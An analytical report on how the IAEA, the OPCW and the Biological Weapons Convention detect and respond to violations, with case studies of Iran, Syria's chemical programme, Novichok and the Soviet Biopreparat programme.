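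Inspectors cannot tell from a particle alone how it reached the place where they found it, so a state can nearly always offer an innocent explanation. When samples from the Egyptian research centre at Inshas contained highly enriched uranium, Egypt suggested that it had arrived on contaminated transport containers. More than two years later, the IAEA still had not identified the source.

In Syria's case, the IAEA weighed all the evidence together and concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month. Carlson considers this kind of reasoning legitimate. Safeguards agreements cover diversion for "purposes unknown", so the Board can act before anyone finds a bomb, but the evidence should make a violation more likely than not.

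The IAEA also had a stronger tool that it did not use in Syria, the special inspection. It may request one when it considers a state's information inadequate, including at undeclared sites. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) argued that the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open the suspected locations and then requested a special inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, saw no obvious legal basis for that. Findlay finds this reasoning odd, and Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department before Heinonen, points out that Blix had publicly asserted the right as Director General in 1992.

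Of the eight cases, only Romania had a special inspection, which it requested itself. North Korea refused one, and the IAEA requested none in the other six. UNIDIR suggests that going so many years without using special inspections may have raised the threshold for requesting one. The IAEA also has a practical reason to be cautious, since it cannot force its way in if the state refuses.

### Iran from exposure to referral

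On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had been briefing the IAEA about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, and the United States had reportedly just done so again. Findlay thinks the IAEA was able to act this time because the allegations were specific and public.

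Iran promised a visit for October but delayed it until February 2003. It then admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant and Arak a plant for heavy water, which some reactors use. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had not reported importing uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Iran argued that it did not have to report the Natanz plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. That had once been the rule, but every other state with such arrangements had since agreed to report new facilities as soon as it planned them.

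By November 2003 the IAEA had documented years of concealment by Iran, but its Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. The delay had more to do with politics than detection. ElBaradei's reports used the word "breaches" and avoided "non-compliance", because under the IAEA's Statute a formal finding leads to the Security Council. ElBaradei feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the NPT, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq had made many governments wary of what a referral might lead to. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were also negotiating with Iran, which agreed to suspend enrichment in 2003 and again in 2004. The first deal collapsed in 2004 and the second in 2005, when Iran removed IAEA seals and resumed preparing uranium for enrichment.

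The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. It referred Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, almost three and a half years after the press conference.

### Two cases that stayed with the Board

The Board made no formal finding against South Korea or Egypt and referred neither to the Security Council. Both had cooperated once their undeclared activity became known, the quantities of material were small, and the IAEA saw no sign of military involvement.

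Goldschmidt considers both decisions mistakes. South Korea had denied in 1999 that it had separated plutonium, and in 2002 and 2003 it refused to let the IAEA visit its laser laboratory. Egypt had failed to declare fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent and 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in preparing uranium for enrichment. It had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories between 1990 and 2003. Nobody on the Board had treated Iran's undeclared centrifuge tests as trivial, though they used only 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride.

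Politics affected the outcome too. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons, and a referral would have been embarrassing while the Board had still not referred Iran. Goldschmidt proposed recording both cases as non-compliance but reporting them to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as the Board had done with Libya. That would have treated similar cases the same way without punishing states that had corrected their behaviour.

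### How much the IAEA found for itself

Roberts judged that the IAEA itself had detected violations in only one of the four most prominent cases, North Korea. American intelligence, Iranian exiles and the Libyan government had exposed the others. The count is right, but Roberts doubtfully attributes the North Korean detection to additional legal authority. The decisive plutonium analysis came from ordinary inspections, five years before the Additional Protocol existed. American satellite pictures helped with the waste sites but not with dating the plutonium.

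UNIDIR credits standard safeguards with discovering two of the eight cases, North Korea and Egypt. In Egypt, IAEA staff noticed scientific publications that described work the country had never reported. Three states reported themselves, and outside information exposed the other three. Among the five states that UNIDIR regards as having worked on nuclear weapons, the IAEA was the first to find the activity only in North Korea. Herman Nackaerts, the IAEA's head of safeguards in 2011, said in a speech that the system had been "manifestly failing" to detect activities such as those in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran.

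However, counting only who raised the alarm first undervalues the inspectors. The exiles named two sites in Iran, and inspectors uncovered much of the rest. South Korea also confessed partly because of pressure, since according to Heinonen the IAEA had suspected for up to a decade that the country was not being open. The IAEA therefore deserves more credit as an investigator, but not for raising the first alarm about a secret weapons programme.

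### Programmes that nobody found or nobody began

The IAEA's detection rate could be lower than two in eight, because the eight cases include only violations that came to light. If another eight states had successfully hidden something, the rate would be two in sixteen. The known cases give some reason to suspect there were others. Romania's experiment stayed secret for seven years and surfaced because the government fell, and the full extent of Iraq's programme emerged because Iraq lost a war. Small programmes are especially easy to miss. ElBaradei conceded after the Libyan case that no verification system can detect small items that are easy to conceal.

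The count also omits governments that gave up the idea of undeclared nuclear work for fear of getting caught. Roberts suggests that the Additional Protocol deterred South Korea to some extent, perhaps by stopping work that would otherwise have continued. The timing does not support this very well, since the scientists ran the enrichment experiments in 2000 and then dismantled the equipment, and the protocol came into force only in 2004. South Korea also maintained that its government had not known of the experiments, in which case the government had no decision to reconsider.

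There is better evidence that accountancy changed how states cheated. Most of the hidden work used material that the state had never declared, which suggests that governments expected inspectors to notice if declared material went missing. Secretly obtaining uranium and building plants to process it takes time and money and creates more opportunities for discovery. But UNIDIR concludes that some governments still did not think the risk of detection was high enough to make them give up.

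### Relying on other countries' intelligence

The IAEA buys satellite images and reads scientific journals, but it has no spies and cannot intercept communications. UNIDIR states that finding activity at a secret site usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks. The agency therefore depends on intelligence from member states, which have their own reasons for sharing or withholding it.

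States have sometimes withheld intelligence about undeclared nuclear activity from the IAEA for a long time. Israel told the United States about the Syrian reactor in 2006, but the IAEA heard of it only seven months after it was bombed, when the best evidence was gone. Israel later refused to give the IAEA the information behind its suspicions. In Libya, American and British specialists had visited more than ten sites before the IAEA knew there was a case. The two governments planned to remove the equipment themselves until Libya insisted on involving the agency.

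Secret evidence is also easy to dispute. In 2011 the IAEA received documents indicating that Iran had sought foreign help with weapon design, including from a former Soviet nuclear scientist. The governments that supplied the documents did not reveal their sources, and Iran dismissed the matter as "100 percent political". Roberts thinks doubts about the evidence delayed international action. The intelligence may also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

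Inspectors can reduce these risks by checking a tip on site, as they could with the exiles' claims about Natanz. At Dair Alzour, however, they had only a cleared site and a few particles of uranium. Syria and Iran both contested evidence against them, but other governments generally accepted what inspectors had measured. UNIDIR overstates the agreement when it says that member states never openly challenged the IAEA's technical findings in the eight cases, even when they disagreed about how to respond.

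## Inspecting the chemical industry, and what inspectors missed in Syria

Nuclear inspectors track a few materials that most industries never touch. Chemical inspectors have much more to monitor, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics or ink, and a lawful plant may hold tonnes of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans chemicals according to their intended use, but bases inspections mostly on a list of chemicals.

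### A ban defined by purpose

Under the Convention, every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, defines the ban by the holder's purpose rather than by a list of items. The Convention also counts munitions designed to release toxic chemicals as chemical weapons, even when they are empty.

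Waterworks, for example, can disinfect drinking water with chlorine without having to justify it, but soldiers who drop a cylinder of it from a helicopter are using a chemical weapon. Quantity can also reveal the purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify having a few grams of nerve agent, but not a warehouse full.

Tear gas is harder to monitor. The Convention lets police use it against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Two laboratories found the tear gas CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected along its front lines, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). States must declare the tear gas they hold for law enforcement but do not have to accept routine inspections of it, so the OPCW cannot verify that they keep it for policing.

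The criterion has the advantage of covering chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Its drawback is that instruments can identify the chemical in a drum but not its purpose, which inspectors have to infer from the quantity, the surrounding equipment and the owner's records. Governments can also disagree about what a permitted purpose allows. In 2021 the members decided that law enforcement does not justify spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl, because the effects can be serious and lasting.

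### The schedules

The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, so that inspectors have something definite to check. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals (roughly, compounds of carbon). Some of these plants have equipment that could also make a weapon agent.

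| Class | Example | Lawful use of the example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Testing protective equipment | 100 g a year, for research and medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a choking agent of the First World War | Plastics and pesticides | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
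| Other chemical production facilities | Acetic acid | Paints, glues and textiles | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Some chemicals have stricter limits than the table gives. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and a facility that makes them for protective purposes must declare any amount. Three especially toxic Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds. For example, a plant must declare BZ, an agent that causes delirium, from 1 kg and can be inspected from 10 kg. In the fourth class, a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in nerve agents and mustard gas. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

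These thresholds make sense for a treaty about armies, which have used chemical weapons by the tonne. They offer much less protection against small groups. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of sarin. A firm that uses nine tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it, but that amount is too small to trigger routine inspections.

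Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and because it contains no carbon, its producers do not fall into the fourth class either. Routine inspections therefore did not apply to chlorine, the chemical that Syrian government forces would use most often, even though the ban covered it from the start.

### Routine inspections of industry

In a routine inspection, inspectors check whether a plant matches its declaration. They tour the site, compare production records with what the state has reported, and check whether the equipment suits the declared products. They also look for signs that the plant is making Schedule 1 chemicals. At a Schedule 2 plant, they give at least 48 hours' notice and can normally stay for up to 96 hours. At Schedule 3 plants and those in the fourth class, they give 120 hours' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours. Five days is long enough for an operator to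 move drums and rewrite records, but removing every trace of a chemical from pipes and drains is harder.

The Convention also limits how many inspections a country has to accept each year. For Schedule 3 plants and the fourth class combined, the maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or twenty, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections. A country with 340 sites reaches the limit of twenty, so one with 1,000 can receive no more than that, and each of its plants is much less likely to be inspected.

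In 2014, the OPCW's members set a target of 241 industry inspections a year. The OPCW cut the number during the COVID-19 pandemic, planned 200 for 2025 and 210 for 2026, and expected to return to 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 sites worldwide are open to inspection, so even 241 visits a year would reach each site about once in twenty years if the OPCW spread them evenly. It visits plants with the most dangerous chemicals much more often.

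Inspectors rarely take samples on these visits. The OPCW planned six sampling missions for 2025, or 3 per cent of that year's industry inspections. At the other plants it relied on records, interviews and what inspectors could see.

Declarations also depend on national law, because a government cannot declare what its companies have no duty to report. By November 2025, 131 of the 193 member states had passed comprehensive legislation to implement the Convention, and the other 62 had partial laws or none.

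The OPCW has never announced that a routine industry inspection uncovered a weapons programme. As with nuclear safeguards, the inspections may have deterred such programmes, or there may have been few to find. Routine inspections were unlikely to expose a military programme at sites that a state had not declared.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The OPCW's verification is most thorough when a state admits to having chemical weapons. The state lists its munitions and bulk chemicals by type, quantity and place. Inspectors check the inventory and seal the stores. They stay at the destruction plant while it runs, and count and measure what goes in. The Convention prohibits some cheap disposal methods, including dumping weapons at sea, burying them and burning them in open pits.

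Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States owned well over nine-tenths of it. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) called completing this destruction one of the Convention's main goals.

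Both countries were years late. The Convention allowed ten years for destruction and a single extension of five, which ended in April 2012. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalled in a speech that there was no legal basis for a further extension. After long and sometimes fierce debates, the members let the countries with large stockpiles continue under additional transparency measures. Cost, local opposition and the difficulty of the work caused the delay, and inspectors could watch the destruction throughout. The members could be lenient because nobody doubted that it was under way.

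No other international inspectorate has verified the elimination of such a large arsenal, but the total covers only what states declared, and four countries remain outside the Convention. Weapons left over from earlier wars come under separate rules. By October 2025, Japan and China had recovered 170,762 chemical weapons items that Japan had abandoned in China, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659 of them.

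### Novichok and the limits of a list

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, disclosed its existence in the early 1990s, around the time negotiators were finishing the Convention. The Convention's schedules did not include Novichoks.

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a novichok in Salisbury, England. In July Dawn Sturgess died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

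The attack was illegal even though the chemical was on no schedule, because the general purpose criterion applies to any poison that somebody intends to use as a weapon. But states did not have to declare small-scale production of novichoks as Schedule 1 activity, and the one-tonne limit on national holdings did not apply to them. Inspectors' instruments were also less likely to identify them, because the instruments compare each sample with a library of chemicals that the member states have approved.

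Members can change the schedules without going through the full treaty amendment procedure. On 27 November 2019 they adopted two proposals by consensus, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia. Together the proposals added four entries to Schedule 1, covering novichoks and another group of nerve agents called carbamates. The change, the first to the schedules since the Convention began, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and more than 25 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

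Most of the new entries describe families of related molecules, as the older entry for sarin does, so that a chemist cannot get around the list by changing a few atoms. Even so, the list was soon incomplete. After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled two of the new entries in structure but was not in the schedules.

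A longer list would not fully solve this problem. Broad entries can catch harmless products and burden the companies that make them, and publishing the structure of a new agent helps people who want to copy it. A gap in the list does less damage under the Convention than it would under a treaty that banned only listed chemicals, because it weakens inspection but leaves the ban intact.

### Syria joins and hands over its stockpile

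On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, and by the American government's estimate more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes. To avoid them, and under Russian and American pressure, Syria agreed to reveal and surrender its chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. It joined the Convention on 14 September, and on 27 September the Security Council made its disarmament binding in resolution 2118.

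Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations oversaw their removal through the port of Latakia, and the last shipment left on 23 June 2014. The crew of an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had destroyed the rest by January 2016. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

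Removing a chemical arsenal during a war, in about nine months, was unprecedented. It was possible because the Syrian government thought keeping the declared weapons was riskier than giving them up, and because Russia, its main ally, supported the plan.

### A declaration that stayed incomplete

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. The team interviewed Syrian officials, visited sites, took samples and compared the answers. Samples from several places contained traces of agents that Syria had not declared there. Syria responded by amending its declaration, eventually more than a dozen times. In 2014, for example, it added a facility for making ricin, a poison from castor beans.

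The amendments answered some questions but raised others. The OPCW reported 26 outstanding issues from 2014 onwards and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to that month's edition of its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had either not declared or not allowed inspectors to verify.

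Like the IAEA in North Korea, the inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong but not how much was missing. The Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member requested one in Syria.

### Continued attacks and the dispute over blame

Chemical attacks resumed before the last of the declared stockpile had left Syria. In April 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to examine reports of chlorine dropped on opposition-held towns. The mission could say whether an attack had taken place but had no mandate to say who was responsible.

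The Security Council filled that gap in August 2015 by setting up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the United Nations. The Council created it for one year and later extended it for another. The investigators held Syrian government forces responsible for several attacks and the Islamic State responsible for others.

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed scores of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Laboratories compared the sarin with samples of a precursor from the large stock Syria had surrendered in 2014, and found the same telltale impurities in both. The investigators concluded that the government was responsible for the attack and that the sarin's makers had most likely used precursor from Syria's original stockpile, which would mean Syria had kept some of it back.

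Russia vetoed the next extension of the investigation three times in October and November 2017, and the mandate expired with several important cases still open. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, more diplomatically attributed this to "disagreements" among Security Council members.

### How the OPCW gained the power to name perpetrators

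Supporters of the investigation moved it to a body where no state had a veto. The Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all the Convention's members, can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. In spring 2018, 65 states asked for a special session. On 27 June the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia voted against.

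Arias then set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which takes cases where the OPCW has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used and the earlier investigation had issued no report. The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that party was responsible, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The Syrian government refused to let the team into the country, so it worked from interviews, videos, satellite images, weapon fragments and laboratory results. It first gained access in February 2025.

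The team had published five reports by early 2026:

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Perpetrator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on two days, chlorine on the other | Syrian Air Force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
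| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force |

The newest report is typical in its detail. According to the March edition of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the team concluded that a military helicopter from Hama airbase dropped at least one yellow cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita. The cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital and injured 35 people whom the team could name and dozens more. The report appeared more than nine years after the attack.

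Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons (L'Orient Today, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The attack on Douma caused the fiercest argument, because two former OPCW inspectors disputed the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion that chlorine was the likely weapon. The identification team later examined the theory that the attack was staged and found no support for it. The team's finding on Douma is stronger than its critics acknowledge, but the dispute gave governments that opposed the OPCW's new role a reason to reject the organization's work.

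The OPCW's power to name perpetrators applies only to Syria. Arias told the members in 2025 that getting the Conference to grant a general power in 2018 had been "out of the question". Elsewhere, the OPCW can lend experts to a state that asks for help with its own investigation. On its visits to Ukraine, it identified the chemical in the samples but not who had used it. When three African states raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan in 2025, the OPCW could not open a case on its own initiative.

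### Demands and suspension

Naming the Syrian Air Force had few immediate consequences. In July 2020, after the report on the Ltamenah attacks, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used in them. Syria also had to declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve every open question about its original declaration, but it did none of this.

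On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend several of Syria's rights as a member. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the OPCW. Newsday reported that no member had received such a penalty before. The suspension publicly marked Syria as a violator, but it gave inspectors no more access and took away little that the government needed. Syria had met none of the demands when President Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024.

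### What emerged after the Assad government fell

The OPCW wrote to the new authorities the next day to remind them that a change of government did not cancel Syria's obligations. Arias visited Damascus on 8 February 2025, the first Director-General to do so. The new government promised to cooperate, and inspectors began visiting sites in March.

Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved. By November 2025 its experts had visited 19 sites, 15 of them undeclared, and had spoken with people who had worked in the programme. Arias told the members that the visits confirmed the OPCW's long-standing reports that the former government had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declaration.

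The new government also handed over 37 boxes of documents, containing about 50,000 pages. Samples from decaying buried barrels tested positive for two chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could examine them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

Inspectors made their first large find in May 2026. At several undeclared locations in the centre of the country and near the northern coast, they found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets designed for chemical weapons, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents. In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the newly found material.

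On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*. The original condition was that Syria meet all the demands of 2020, but the Council restored its rights before it had done so. Keeping to that condition would have penalised a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrecy.

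In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, told the Security Council in September that these were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the American representative said that the munitions still awaiting destruction were empty. They included bombs and rockets of the types used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, confirmed the figure of 42 in November and said the bombs had previously been undeclared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

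Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the OPCW's annual conference on 23 November 2026 that the country had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. Shatta (2026) covered the speech for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. The OPCW itself has reported on the bombs, but the available account of the missile's destruction comes from the Syrian government.

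The search is still difficult, even with the government's cooperation. Some areas must first be cleared of mines, and the government lacks the money and equipment to do all the work alone. Air strikes by a neighbouring country delayed one OPCW mission in July 2025, and fighting in the region forced the staff to leave in March 2026. The OPCW's regular budget doesn't cover most of the cost, so the work depends on voluntary contributions. By August 2026, these covered the expected expenses for 2026 and 2027.

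### How well the mission worked

Removing the declared stockpile was a real gain because it took about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals away from a government that had used sarin on its own people, and kept them from armed groups that might have captured them. After 2014, most of the attacks that investigators attributed to the government involved chlorine, which is far less lethal than sarin. The loss of the stockpile probably explains part of this change. Chlorine also suited the government because it is an ordinary industrial chemical that leaves less distinctive evidence.

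The mission reduced Syria's arsenal but did not end the government's ability to make or use nerve agents. The government kept enough of the arsenal to go on killing people, as the sarin attacks of 2017 showed well before anybody found the hidden bombs.

Arias said in 2025 that the former authorities had tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead the OPCW. Inspectors refused for more than a decade to accept Syria's declaration as complete, and the discoveries of 2026 showed that they were right. But the authorities still hid bombs, rockets, a production facility and a nerve agent ingredient for as long as they held power. Inspectors found the munitions about fourteen months after starting work with a government that wanted them found.

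Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Vassily Nebenzia, accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the Syrian case for more than ten years in order to blame the former government, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). He also demanded verifiable evidence, which is fair, particularly for findings that rest on interviews. His accusation of delay is much weaker, because closing the case earlier would have meant certifying as complete a declaration that omitted dozens of munitions.

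While Assad ruled, better laboratories or more inspectors would have helped only a little. The OPCW already knew that the declaration was false. It lacked the locations, the documents and the testimony of people who had worked in the programme, all of which the government controlled. Similarly, the full extent of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and Romania came out only after a defeat or a change of government.

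The amount of agent still missing is uncertain. The 42 bombs were empty, and nobody has publicly accounted for all the agent that Syria may have made to fill such weapons. Some may have been used in attacks, some destroyed without records, and some may still be in the ground at a site inspectors have yet to visit.

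## The biological weapons ban that has no inspectors

Chemical inspectors in Syria could at least check a declaration against the evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention does not require its members to declare anything, and its only permanent staff are four people in a Geneva support unit, who organise meetings and collect paperwork for 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

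### What members promise, and what they can do about a breach

The ban covers germs and toxins (poisons made by living things) of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, as well as weapons designed to spread them. It uses the same general purpose criterion as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but without the schedules and thresholds. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, for example, but the ban does not specify how many grams would be too many.

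A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Members have rarely done either formally. In 1997 Cuba called a consultative meeting and alleged that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island. The diplomats who handled the case reached no conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

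Russia called the next such meeting in September 2022, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine that the United States said were doing public health work. Russia then made the first formal complaint to the Security Council. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for an investigation. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

Since the late 1980s members have also exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and past weapons work. By December 2025, 117 members, or 62 per cent, had submitted a report that year, the sixth annual record in a row, according to CBW Events (2025), a monitoring service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

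Nobody checks the reports that states exchange under the ban. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes broad agreement that they are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, add that their accuracy is in doubt, hardly anybody analyses them, and many are not public. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the first year without mentioning its own weapons programme.

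### Why biological weapons are hard to verify

The negotiators left out inspections on purpose. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes a British minister who told a disarmament conference in July 1969 that verification was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". The minister argued that the germs an army might use are generally the same ones medicine needs, and that a building the size of a small house could produce enough of them for military purposes. Britain did want alleged attacks to be investigated, but the final text of 1971 was weaker on this point than the British draft.

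Small amounts matter far more for biological weapons than for chemical ones. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an aircraft spreading 100 kg of anthrax spores over Washington on a calm, clear night could kill between one and three million people. Syria's declared chemical stockpile weighed 13,000 times as much as those spores.

Germs also multiply and die, so inspectors cannot track them with the material balances they use for nuclear material. One milligram of bacteria that doubles every half hour would in theory grow to about a tonne in 15 hours, because 30 doublings multiply it about a billion times. In practice growth stops when the bacteria run out of food or space, so output depends on the size of the tank and the supply of nutrients, and hardly at all on the starting amount. A state could also destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it from a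 vial.

Inspectors can learn little from the equipment alone. A fermenter, a tank for growing microorganisms under controlled conditions, can produce vaccines, antibiotics, beer or anthrax. Food and drug companies also use the dryers and mills that make a powder fine enough to inhale. Lawful plants sterilise their tanks between batches, so inspectors cannot treat a clean fermenter as suspicious. Genetic tests may still find DNA fragments in a filter or drain, but anthrax occurs naturally in the soil of many countries, so a trace may have an innocent source.

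The Pentagon tested part of this in 1999 and 2000. In a project called Bacchus, one of its agencies bought ordinary commercial equipment, built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert and produced a harmless substitute for anthrax, partly to learn what signs such a plant would give off. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001. The United States considered the work defensive and lawful but had not mentioned it in its annual reports to other members. A foreign inspector who found the plant would have had trouble telling whether the work was defensive.

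### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary states. Shortly before the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise while developing weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its height. Alibek also ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. It had ten 20,000-litre fermenters and was designed to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime mobilisation.

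The programme violated the convention for 17 years, until President Boris Yeltsin ordered its end in 1992. Other governments had one strong early clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a nearby military laboratory and raised the matter in March 1980, but it had no way under the convention to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible.

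One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, investigated on site after the Soviet Union collapsed. He and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been on weekdays in early April 1979, and published the results in *Science* in 1994. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military compound, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, whereas bad meat would not have spread in a straight line. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

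Yeltsin had already admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The method was simple enough that a visiting team could have used it in 1979, but it took 13 years to get permission to interview the families and walk around the city.

Defectors supplied most of the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Under private pressure from London and Washington, the Soviet government let American and British specialists visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts, including Alibek, had prepared a cover story. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the visitors found a chamber with dents that looked like marks from explosive tests, and were told that a workman had made them with a hammer. At a virus institute in Siberia, an employee accidentally revealed that the laboratory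 worked with smallpox. The visitors left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme, but the Soviet government continued to deny having one. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme was offensive.

That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a fuller set of visits that were to include unrestricted access, samples and interviews. The visits began with non-military sites. American and British teams went to four in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by drug companies. Visits to military laboratories were to follow, but the three governments never agreed on the terms, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russian officials had invoked reciprocity to demand as much from American industry as the visitors wanted from the Russian army. No Western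 inspector has been inside the main Russian military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has asserted in its yearly compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

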